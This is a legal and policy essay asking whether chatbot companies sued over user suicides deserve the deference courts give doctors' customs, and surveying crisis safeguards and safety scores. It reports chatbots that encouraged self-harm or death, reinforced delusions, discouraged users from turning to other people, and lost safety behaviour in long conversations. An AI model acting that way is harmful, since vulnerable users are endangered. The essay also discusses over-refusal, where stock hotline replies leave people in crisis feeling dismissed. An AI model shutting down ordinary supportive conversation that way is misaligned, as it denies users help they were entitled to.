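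In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Judge McNair told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he had followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. The jury found for the hospital. This is still the test for diagnosis and treatment, according to Gatehouse Law's *Invitation to treat?* (2023). It protects doctors even more than a rule based on majority custom would, because the support of one responsible body of doctors is enough, even if most of the profession disagrees.

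The House of Lords added a limit forty years later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. Lord Browne-Wilkinson recounts that Patrick Bolitho, aged two, suffered catastrophic brain damage at St. Bartholomew's Hospital in January 1984 after his breathing failed. The nurses had called a doctor, but she did not come. The hospital admitted this was careless, but the doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable.

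In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the Lords ruled for the hospital but held that a judge can reject professional opinion that is not "reasonable or responsible," in a passage reproduced by isurv. The experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a conclusion that stands up to logic. Browne-Wilkinson expected judges to find only rarely that they had not. English courts therefore check a profession's reasoning but do not usually substitute their own.

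### *Helling v. Carey*

The most famous American departure from the rule is the Washington Supreme Court's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling got contact lenses from two ophthalmologists, Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin, in 1959. She went back nine times between September 1963 and September 1968, and they blamed her trouble on the lenses. In October 1968 Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease that can destroy the optic nerve with few early symptoms. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

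Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. Carey testified that the disease affected about one person in 25,000 under 40, compared with 2 or 3 percent of people over 40. Under the medical custom rule, the experts' agreement should have decided the case for the doctors, and the jury did find for them.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Hunter quoted *The T.J. Hooper* and reasoned that the pressure test was simple, cheap, harmless and reliable, while the disease was devastating if nobody caught it. He concluded that the one patient in 25,000 under 40 who had the disease was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. Helling had asked only for a jury instruction that would let her argue that the profession's standard was too low. The court went further and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving a new jury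 to decide only the damages.

Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession recommended. In a concurring opinion, he suggested that holding them liable was really strict liability. He would have imposed strict liability where a well-known, harmless test gives a definitive result, early treatment works, and the damage is permanent without treatment.

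The court's medical reasoning was weak. On Carey's figures, patients over 40 were 500 to 750 times more likely to have glaucoma, which is a good reason to test them first. Doctors would have had to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one case. If each test had cost $5, finding that case would have cost $125,000, perhaps a fair price for saving someone's sight. But the court did not consider the healthy patients whom the test would wrongly flag, since high pressure does not prove that a patient has glaucoma. If the test had flagged only 2 percent of healthy patients, about 500 people would have faced further examination and worry for each patient it helped.

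Five years later, in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the same court heard evidence that a single pressure reading could also miss glaucoma, because pressure in the early stages can swing from normal to clearly abnormal within a day. Elisabeth Gates, aged 54, had borderline readings at her first visit to a Seattle eye clinic, but her doctor told her that everything was all right. She returned twelve times in two years before the clinic diagnosed glaucoma, and by then she was functionally blind. The court accepted that the readings were "arguably inconclusive" and held that jurors could find that her doctor should have used two other simple tests. This decision is easier to defend than the earlier one because the doctor had already seen a warning sign.

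Washington's legislature tried to overturn *Helling* in 1975. The original bill would have judged doctors by the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the final statute referred to the skill, care and learning "possessed" by them. The majority in *Gates* relied on that word. It reasoned that eye doctors possessed the skill to give the extra tests even if they did not usually give them, so *Helling* still applied. Justice Dolliver dissented, pointing to a committee report that described the original bill as restoring the old rule. The majority offered little explanation of why legislators would have intended the change in wording to have such a large effect.

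A later Washington statute required the care expected of a "reasonably prudent" health care provider. In *Harris v. Groth* (1983), Utter, now writing for the majority, read the statute as confirming *Helling*'s principle, according to LexPlug. *Helling* itself has been less of a threat to doctors outside Washington. Peters's research and the American Law Institute's new restatement both treat the case as famous, but the restatement's commentary calls it "anomalous."

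A chatbot company could use Utter's conditions to distinguish *Helling*. Software that scans messages for signs of suicide may be inexpensive and well known, but its results are not definitive, and a false alarm could cut off someone who only wanted to talk about grief. The company would have more trouble distinguishing *Gates*, because once its software had flagged a user several times, it could not justify doing nothing further by saying that such users are rare.

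### Telling patients about risks

Courts stopped deferring to medical custom sooner, and more completely, on what doctors must tell their patients. *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) concerned a surgeon in Washington, D.C., who operated on a 19-year-old clerk's back without mentioning a roughly 1 percent risk of paralysis. The clerk was partly paralyzed afterwards. The federal appeals court held that a doctor must disclose a risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding on treatment, whatever other doctors customarily do. Medical expertise is necessary to identify the risk, but not to decide whether a patient would want to know about it. The states have since divided fairly evenly between this approach and one based on what doctors usually disclose.

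In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court (2015) adopted much the same test and added that a doctor must also disclose a risk that she knows, or should know, matters to this particular patient. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not tell her that the baby's shoulders had a 9 to 10 percent chance of getting stuck during birth. The obstetrician feared that most women who heard this would choose a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests, according to Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that Montgomery had a right to make the choice herself, and that doctors cannot reduce the importance of a risk to a percentage.

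The court has since limited that principle. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient because she did not think they were appropriate for him. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains that the justices applied *Bolam* to decide which alternatives are reasonable. A doctor must therefore discuss every reasonable option, but the profession still has a large influence on which options count as reasonable.

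By analogy, a court might trust AI companies to design their safeguards but not to decide what users should know. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would probably want to know about the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI has acknowledged, whether or not other companies disclosed similar weaknesses. A doctor's duty to disclose arises from a treatment relationship, so a family suing OpenAI would instead have to rely on the ordinary duty to warn about a product.

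### How many states have left the rule

Peters counted eleven states, plus the District of Columbia, whose courts had expressly refused to treat medical custom as conclusive. Another nine had adopted a "reasonable physician" standard without discussing custom directly. Together they made up about 40 percent of American jurisdictions. Experts still testify in these jurisdictions, but their testimony concerns what doctors should do rather than what doctors ordinarily do.

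Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, adds that a majority of states now use model jury instructions with a reasonable-physician test or something like it. Peters's source is an unpublished memorandum by an adviser to the American Law Institute. But Satz and Vertinsky (2025), in *Customary Corruption*, reviewed cases and statutes and concluded that custom still plays a critical role in most states. They want courts to abandon the custom rule for prescribing, because drug companies can influence what doctors customarily prescribe.

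Much of the disagreement comes from deciding what to count. Wisconsin is on Peters's 2002 list of states that had abandoned the rule, yet his later article quotes a 2017 Wisconsin case in which judges said that customary care need not be scientifically tested. California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, is also unclear. A state appeal court held in 1992 that "actual or accepted practice" defines professional prudence, but under the state's model instruction, jurors consider what other reasonably careful practitioners would do. Peters did not put California in either group.

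Peters welcomes the change, partly because medical customs can be very poor. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies for decades while confident cancer specialists blocked the trials that would have tested the operation. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Doctors who own a laboratory order more laboratory tests. A rule based on custom protects these practices and puts a doctor who adopts a better treatment early at risk of liability.

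In the studies Peters collects, jurors mostly seem to side with doctors, although the usual objection is that they cannot understand medicine and will side with the injured patient. Doctors won about half the trials that independent medical reviewers thought the patient should have won. Patients won only 10 to 20 percent of the cases the reviewers considered weak, and the reviewers disagreed with one another more often than that.

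On May 17, 2024, members of the American Law Institute approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice (American Law Institute, 2024). Its Section 5 defines reasonable medical care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" and adds "in the same or similar circumstances." Doctors still set the standard, but by what they regard as competent, not simply by what they usually do. If most doctors skip a test that they would consider necessary, a jury can still find a doctor negligent for skipping it.

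The drafters chose not to use "reasonable physician" wording. Peters, who advised them, thinks they feared that jurors would invent their own medical norms. Early drafts included language that came close to presuming that custom was good enough. Patients' lawyers objected most strongly, which surprised Peters, and the drafters removed that language in January 2024.

Two details of the restatement could interest lawyers in the chatbot cases. The circumstances jurors consider include anything the provider told the patient or the public about its skill. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, Section 6 lets a provider cite an authoritative practice guideline as evidence of competent care, but a patient cannot use the guideline to prove a breach. No state has to follow the restatement, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a 2025 article in the medical journal JAMA, advises doctors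 that many courts will rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

### Suicide risk and the schools of therapy

Custom is especially hard to identify in mental health care. A psychoanalyst, a cognitive behavioral therapist and a psychiatrist who mainly prescribes drugs may treat the same depression differently, and the respectable minority defense allows for this. A dispute between Rafael Osheroff and Chestnut Lodge, a private hospital in Maryland, concerned the limits of that defense. Osheroff, a doctor with severe depression, entered the hospital in 1979. The staff gave him intensive psychotherapy for seven months and no antidepressants, and he got worse. His family moved him to another hospital, which prescribed drugs, and he recovered within months. He sued Chestnut Lodge. An arbitration panel found in his favor, but the parties settled before any court decided whether a hospital could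 rely on its own school of therapy when another treatment had better evidence.

Not every practice counts as a school. In *Hammer v. Rosen* (1960), witnesses said that a New York psychiatrist known for an unusual treatment of schizophrenia had beaten a patient. The state's highest court held that the patient needed no expert to prove that this was improper. A family could similarly argue that it needs no expert to prove that a chatbot acted improperly by encouraging someone to die. It would need experts for harder questions, such as whether the chatbot should have ended the conversation.

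Courts do not expect clinicians to predict suicide, because nobody can do it reliably. In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny published a study of 4,800 patients admitted to a veterans' hospital. He tried many combinations of risk factors, but each missed many patients who later died by suicide and flagged far too many who did not. Suicide was rare even in this group, so false alarms far outnumbered correct predictions, as they would if doctors tested every young adult for glaucoma.

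Malpractice courts look mainly at how the clinician reached a decision. Experts typically testify that a competent clinician asks directly about suicidal thoughts, intentions and past attempts, checks the available records, and considers what has changed recently in the patient's life. The clinician then judges how serious the danger is and chooses a response to match, such as an earlier appointment, a safety plan, a call to relatives or admission to a hospital. Good notes matter a great deal because they show that the clinician considered the risk at the time. The clinician also has to repeat the assessment when the patient gets worse.

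Two New York cases show how this process affects whether courts defer to a psychiatrist's judgment. In *Topel v. Long Island Jewish Medical Center* (1981), a psychiatrist had ordered staff to check a suicidal patient every fifteen minutes instead of watching him constantly, and the patient died by suicide. The state's highest court treated the order as a professional judgment, for which the psychiatrist was not liable. In *Bell v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corporation* (1982), a hospital released a man who then seriously injured himself. The psychiatrist had not looked into the man's delusions or obtained his earlier records. An appeals court held that a decision to release a patient receives deference as professional judgment only if it was based on a careful examination.

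Even in this field, competent care can differ from common practice. For decades many clinicians asked suicidal patients to sign a promise not to harm themselves, though there was little evidence that these promises worked. Under a strict custom rule, a clinician who relied on one could have argued in defense that other clinicians did the same. Under the 2024 restatement, a patient's family could call experts to testify that fellow clinicians do not consider the practice competent.

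If courts judged a chatbot company this way, it would have a reasonable defense if clinicians had studied the options, chosen one for good reasons and recorded why. Its defense would be weak if nobody had considered what the chatbot should do when a user returned night after night in a worse state.

### Whether AI companies deserve the same deference

Car makers have already asked for something like the doctors' privilege of being judged by their own customs. Julie Kennon was eleven months old when her mother's 1958 Volkswagen overturned in Arizona in 1970. The battery, inside the passenger compartment, broke and dripped acid on her for seven hours. A jury awarded $1.5 million. Volkswagen argued that, because jurors do not understand engineering, her lawyers should have called an expert to say what a careful car designer would have done in the 1950s.

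In *Rossell v. Volkswagen of America* (1985), the Arizona Supreme Court rejected the argument that car makers, like doctors, should set their own standard of care. The court reasoned that the law trusts doctors to set standards "with primary regard to the protection of the public" rather than to profits, but does not trust car makers to do the same. Peters cites the case as the reason automotive engineers cannot set their own standard. A family suing OpenAI would argue that a company selling subscriptions is in Volkswagen's position.

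The companies' best precedents come from blood banks, which, like the companies, are not doctors. In *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank*, the 1992 California case on "actual or accepted practice," a baby had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1983. No test for the virus existed then, but his family argued that the bank should have screened its blood with a substitute test. Other blood banks were not using the substitute test for that purpose, and the appeal court held that this professional practice protected the defendant. Also in 1992, however, the Colorado Supreme Court let a patient try to prove that the whole blood-banking profession had been careless. It reasoned that a profession could otherwise set its standard "far below a level of care readily attainable," in words quoted by Peters.

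OpenAI could cite *Osborn* to show that a California court has deferred to an organization making difficult technical decisions about a new danger. But blood banks do medical work under doctors' supervision, and California law treats supplying blood as a service rather than a sale. The case would help OpenAI much more if psychiatrists had run the relevant part of its business.

Courts have given several reasons for trusting doctors, and the one that best supports AI companies is that jurors lack relevant knowledge. A jury sees one conversation that ended terribly, but the company must set a policy for hundreds of millions of users, and a safeguard that would have saved one of them might have driven others away from help. Jurors who know about a death may also overestimate how foreseeable it was. The reassuring research on malpractice trials does not fully answer these concerns, because jurors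 may give doctors the benefit of the doubt out of a respect they may not have for an AI company.

Still, jurors decide cases about aircraft and chemical plants with the help of experts, and the companies that build them are not entitled to set their own standard of care. Much of the knowledge that jurors lack in a chatbot case is clinical, and AI engineers lack it too, so if courts should defer to anyone for that reason, they should defer to clinicians.

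Differences in training and licensing favor the families. Doctors go through years of supervised training and examinations, and a state board can stop them from practicing. AI developers have no common training or license, and a company that follows a bad custom has no licensing board to answer to. The company could reply that it employs licensed psychiatrists, and that courts defer to doctors who work for hospitals. That reply is good if the psychiatrists made the decision, but much weaker if they gave advice and a product manager overruled them to meet a launch date.

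Doctors also owe ethical duties to each patient. Washington's court in *Gates* described the duty to disclose an abnormal finding as fiduciary, meaning the doctor must put the patient's interests first. An AI company's directors owe their main duties to the company, which may profit when a user stays longer or keeps paying, even if the conversations are bad for the user. OpenAI could answer that it operates as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but that does not give an individual user a right to loyalty. A better answer is that doctors have financial conflicts too, and had them throughout the years when courts deferred to their customs. However, courts increasingly see those conflicts as a reason to trust doctors less.

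The families have the better argument overall. OpenAI would be asking to be judged by its industry's customs, as doctors traditionally were, but doctors are losing that privilege, and OpenAI lacks the license and the duty to the patient that once justified it. OpenAI might not want the rule, because the rule also counts departures from custom against a defendant. A company that tried a new way of handling a crisis would lose the rule's protection if the experiment went wrong.

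A court could defer more narrowly. If clinicians with authority over the product had chosen between two defensible responses, such as keeping a suicidal user talking or moving quickly to a crisis line, the judge could tell jurors not to find the company negligent merely because they would have preferred the other response. The ordinary standard would still apply to decisions about testing, monitoring and release dates, because they don't require a clinician's judgment.

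## What AI companies do when a user is in distress

Jurors can weigh industry custom only if they know what companies do. OpenAI, the defendant in most of the cases, has described its crisis safeguards in some detail, mostly since families began suing it.

### OpenAI's figures from 2025

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07 percent, or roughly half a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and some people are in both groups. OpenAI warned that both estimates might change significantly because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

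More than 170 clinicians had helped OpenAI in the preceding months. Some wrote ideal replies to messages about mental health, while others rated different models' replies or gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had outside experts review them, and used them to train and grade its models.

OpenAI's automated grader scored the new default model as 91 percent compliant with the company's guides on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the version released in August 2025. Compliance rose from 27 percent to 92 percent on conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. Clinicians separately compared the new model with GPT-4o, the model at the center of the coordinated ChatGPT cases, and found that the new model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm.

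A plaintiff's lawyer would show jurors the 27 percent score. OpenAI would answer that it had picked conversations likely to go wrong, so the score does not reflect typical use. That is a fair answer, but OpenAI also said in the same post that its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would now include psychosis, mania and emotional reliance for future models. Plaintiffs whose cases involve delusions can therefore ask why OpenAI had not routinely tested for them before, which is more awkward for the company to explain.

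The compliance scores also depend on OpenAI's own idea of a good reply. When its clinicians judged whether replies were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If a family sued, either side could probably find a qualified expert to dispute how OpenAI's grader had scored a reply.

The weakness in long conversations, which OpenAI had admitted two months earlier, matters more to most of the lawsuits. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer it should have withheld. OpenAI also said that its blocking software had sometimes let harmful replies through because it rated them as less serious than they were.

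By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. The accompanying chart covered requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, and a model could refuse all of these while still agreeing with a user's delusions for months.

### From a worrying message to an alert

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. If a user says they want to die, ChatGPT should direct them to a crisis line, which is 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers block replies that break the company's rules, with stricter settings for minors and for people who have not logged in. ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions.

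According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models in September 2025. These models work through a problem before they answer, and the company said they follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

When a person starts a new conversation, ChatGPT may still take an earlier one into account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time if a serious concern arises. An ordinary-looking question can then get a more careful answer because of what the person wrote the day before. In OpenAI's tests on conversations about suicide and self-harm, its work on context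 improved safe responses by 50 percent within one long conversation and by 39 percent across several. The company gave no starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

OpenAI may also alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system in which an adult user can nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If software later flags a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message does not include any of the user's conversation with ChatGPT.

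The reviewers are necessary because false alarms can far outnumber correct ones, as with glaucoma tests for young adults. If 1,500 of a million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will raise 1,425 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. OpenAI has not published its detector's error rates, which may be better or worse than these.

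OpenAI gives teenagers more protection if it knows or guesses their age. Since January 2026 it has estimated users' ages from how they use their accounts, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age. It trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or act as a substitute for their real relationships. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects that the child is in acute distress.

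OpenAI's policy on contacting the police has depended on who is in danger. In August 2025, its human reviewers could refer an imminent threat of serious violence against someone else to the police, but the company did not refer cases of self-harm, citing privacy. The following month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, made an exception for teenagers. He wrote that the company would try to reach the parents of a suicidal minor, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

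### The scores from 2026

OpenAI now tests its models against simulated users who keep talking and react to each reply. It reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its safety policies, so a perfect score is 1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, give these results for self-harm:

| Model | Score published in May 2026 | Score published in August 2026 |
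|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | not yet released | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not yet released | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not yet released | 0.911 |

GPT-5.3 Instant's score fell by more than a tenth of a point between May and August. OpenAI explains that its tests, graders and models all change, and warns against comparing scores from different reports. A lawyer who presented two years of these scores as a single trend would mislead the jury.

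The comparison within the August report is sounder. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of messages that broke the self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model anyway. It said that it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate why the results differed.

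If someone came to harm after that release, the family would argue that OpenAI already had a safer design, the version it had just withdrawn. OpenAI would answer that it had made the simulated users hostile and tested the model at its lowest reasoning setting. In its report on the earlier GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that tests before release resemble a worst case, while measurements from real use show how common a problem is. But the August report does not give the size of the trial with real users, which matters because OpenAI had estimated that only 0.05 percent of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. A million messages would include about 500 of these, and if the rate of bad replies to them tripled from 1 to 3 percent, the number of bad replies would rise only from 5 to 15.

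The August report also included OpenAI's first separate scores for teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm but only 0.808 on eating disorders. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, a newer model, did better than Sol in all six teenage categories. It also reported significant gains on test conversations in which no single message reveals the danger.

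The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* that such scores measure only whether a model broke OpenAI's policy, when what matters is whether the reply helped or harmed the user. This is a serious limitation, because a chatbot that answered every sad message with only a hotline number could score close to 1.

### What the competitors do

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described its safeguards in December 2025. A classifier scans conversations on its website and app for signs of suicide risk, and when it finds them, a banner offers local crisis lines. Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk. In longer simulated conversations, it did so 86 percent of the time, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1, a model a few months older. Anthropic used its own tests and its own definition of an appropriate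 reply, so these results don't show whether Claude was safer than ChatGPT. But they support OpenAI's admission that long conversations are harder.

Google announced in April 2026 that Gemini would keep a one-touch link to a crisis line on the screen after someone showed signs of a crisis. Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers and to direct them to expert help. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, and in February it said it was working on alerts for parents about conversations with its AI. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations.

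The table compares these announcements with OpenAI's. "Not stated" means that the announcement did not mention a safeguard, though the company may have one.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers users to crisis help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses separate software to flag risk | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Moves risky conversations to another model | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
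| Suggests breaks | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Treatment of under-18s | Stricter replies, using predicted age | Does not allow them | Stricter replies | Stricter replies; AI characters suspended | No open-ended chat |
| Alerts parents to a crisis | Yes, if accounts are linked | Does not apply | Not stated | Planned | No, only summaries of activity |
| Alerts a contact chosen by an adult | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
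| Has staff review a case before an alert | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publishes scores for long conversations about self-harm | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Independent tests

Outsiders have reached less favorable conclusions than the companies. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Two months later the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported the opposite result in *The Illusion of AI Safety*. The group sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53 percent of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43 percent of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group tested the version supplied to software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and ran the test before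 the October update. The two tests also used different prompts and definitions of a bad answer, so both results could be accurate.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025. The chatbots usually responded well when a tester posing as a teenager mentioned suicide outright. They did worse when signs of trouble emerged gradually over a longer conversation, and the group called all four unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. OpenAI had published its 95 percent figure less than a month before. Common Sense Media also looked at a wider range of problems, including psychosis and eating disorders, in which the user may never ask for dangerous instructions.

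Another kind of test compares chatbots with clinicians. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk in 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude answered the safest questions and declined to answer the most dangerous ones directly, in line with the clinicians' ratings. For questions of intermediate risk, the chatbots' behavior did not follow the ratings. The test used single questions, so it could not detect a safeguard that weakened over the course of a conversation.

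VERA-MH, an open test from the mental health company Spring Health, scores chatbots on whole conversations. One language model plays a person at some risk of suicide and talks to the chatbot. A second model then scores the conversation on questions written with clinicians, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the person toward human help. In a validation study, the scoring model agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. A chatbot that never broke a rule but never asked whether the person was thinking of suicide could do well on OpenAI's test and badly on VERA-MH.

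*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this kind of research and concluded that nobody has shown that any of these tests predicts what happens to high-risk people in real life. Simulated users cannot be harmed, and clinical trials of chatbots usually exclude people in acute danger. The researchers therefore surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year.

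Three quarters of them often found the conversations helpful, and only 3 percent often found them harmful. Yet 54 percent said that a chatbot had at some point encouraged or normalized harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 said so. These numbers depend on memory and count anyone who had at least one such experience in a year, with any chatbot, so they are not failure rates like the companies'. People in worse health may also interpret an ambiguous reply differently. But how often people used AI did not explain the higher rate among those in worse health, and an average score across all users could easily hide that difference.

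### Which safeguards have become customary

The clearest custom is to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to direct the user to crisis help. All five companies describe some version of this practice. It is specific enough for a competitor to copy, and it costs little. A company that launched a chatbot without it today would find it very hard to defend itself. Using software to detect signs of risk is probably customary too, though only three of the five clearly describe it in these announcements.

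Every company now treats minors differently from adults, but their approaches vary. Anthropic excludes minors, Character.AI no longer lets them have open-ended conversations, and OpenAI gives them a more cautious version of ChatGPT. A family suing one of these companies could use the separate treatment of minors to show that the industry recognized a special danger to teenagers. But to prove a custom under *Trimarco*, the family would have to identify one precaution that the defendant should have copied, which would be hard.

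Safety summaries, trusted contacts and human review before an alert seem to be OpenAI's own choices. They show what a company of its size can do, but they do not set a standard for every company. A small startup could plausibly say that it cannot afford trained staff to review cases within an hour at any time of day.

Custom also depends on when the conversation took place. Megan Garcia's son died in February 2024, and Character.AI didn't announce a pop-up with a crisis line until that October, the month she sued. OpenAI introduced most of its more elaborate safeguards after the Raines sued. A court looking at a conversation from early 2025 should consider what companies did then, which was mainly to refuse dangerous requests and suggest a hotline.

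The companies still agree more about which safeguards to have than about how well they should work. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) reported in *AI Chatbots* (2026) a lack of independent safety testing, incident reporting and effective safeguards for commercial chatbots. It also doubted that companies would fix this voluntarily, given the record of social media companies.

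Products designed for mental health are not necessarily more open. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) examined Woebot, a therapy chatbot. Its maker said that it monitored how accurately the system detected concerning language, but published no statistics. Haran and colleagues found no established standards for mental health chatbots. Without such standards, jurors could find that a company had followed the custom of using crisis-detection software but have no customary error rate to compare with that of the company's software.

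The companies could create clearer customs by agreeing on a crisis test and a minimum score, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts usually accept safety standards that help customers, but they look more closely at standards that shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative, and the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from an antitrust claim. A shared crisis test would be legally safer if clinicians and smaller companies helped write it and each company remained free to do more. An agreement not to offer human review because it costs too much would be much harder to defend.

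### The fear that liability will make chatbots refuse to talk

Some researchers think the lawsuits could make chatbots worse. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies already protect themselves by designing some chatbots not to engage with a person in crisis beyond a standard referral to a hotline. A teenager who mentions their distress for the first time and gets a stock message may feel dismissed and not try again. Others may have already called a hotline and had a bad experience.

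Kaveladze and colleagues propose that chatbots should act more like the teachers, religious leaders and peers whom suicide-prevention programs train to notice a crisis. Such a chatbot would ask directly about the danger and keep talking while it helped the person find a manageable next step. It might help them write a safety plan or practice a call to a crisis line. It would also tell them that trained people are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary even if they objected. This proposal comes close to the standard of a trained lay helper. Kaveladze and colleagues also want governments to protect companies from liability if the companies can show they follow agreed guidelines.

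Half of the paper's 14 authors worked for Microsoft while it was being written, and Microsoft is a defendant in some of the ChatGPT cases. This is a reason to examine the paper's request for legal protection closely, though it does not make the argument wrong. The paper also fails to distinguish between refusing to answer a question and withdrawing from the conversation. Its example of a question that chatbots avoid is a request for a painless way to die. A chatbot should refuse to answer that question, but it can keep talking with the user.

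The strongest support for the objection comes from negligence law. Courts find a duty more readily when a chatbot worsens someone's condition than when it fails to help, so a cautious lawyer could advise a company to have its chatbot say as little as possible to anyone who mentions suicide. Families could argue that a cold refusal is careless, particularly from a companion chatbot that has encouraged someone to confide in it for months, but that case would be harder to win.

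OpenAI does not seem to have followed that advice completely. In its report on Astra, OpenAI measured both unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers, and said the new model improved on both. Measuring both is the right way to test the objection, because a company cannot then improve its safety score just by refusing more often. A court could encourage such testing by letting a company rely on evidence that a stricter safeguard had driven people away.

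The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives the objection some support. They asked people to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about suicide and partly want to act on it. Three replies stressed continued conversation, and three offered crisis resources or a person. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the second three replies from that of the first three. A score above zero meant a preference for resources or a person, and the highest possible score was 3. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged 1.30, those with such thoughts averaged 0.54, and those with at least two signs of high risk averaged 0.07.

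The people in most danger were the least enthusiastic about being passed to someone else, though on average they were evenly divided. Some had practical reasons. One feared that going into the hospital would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. But someone who intends to die may also dislike whatever might stop them, and survey preferences do not show which reply would keep a person alive.

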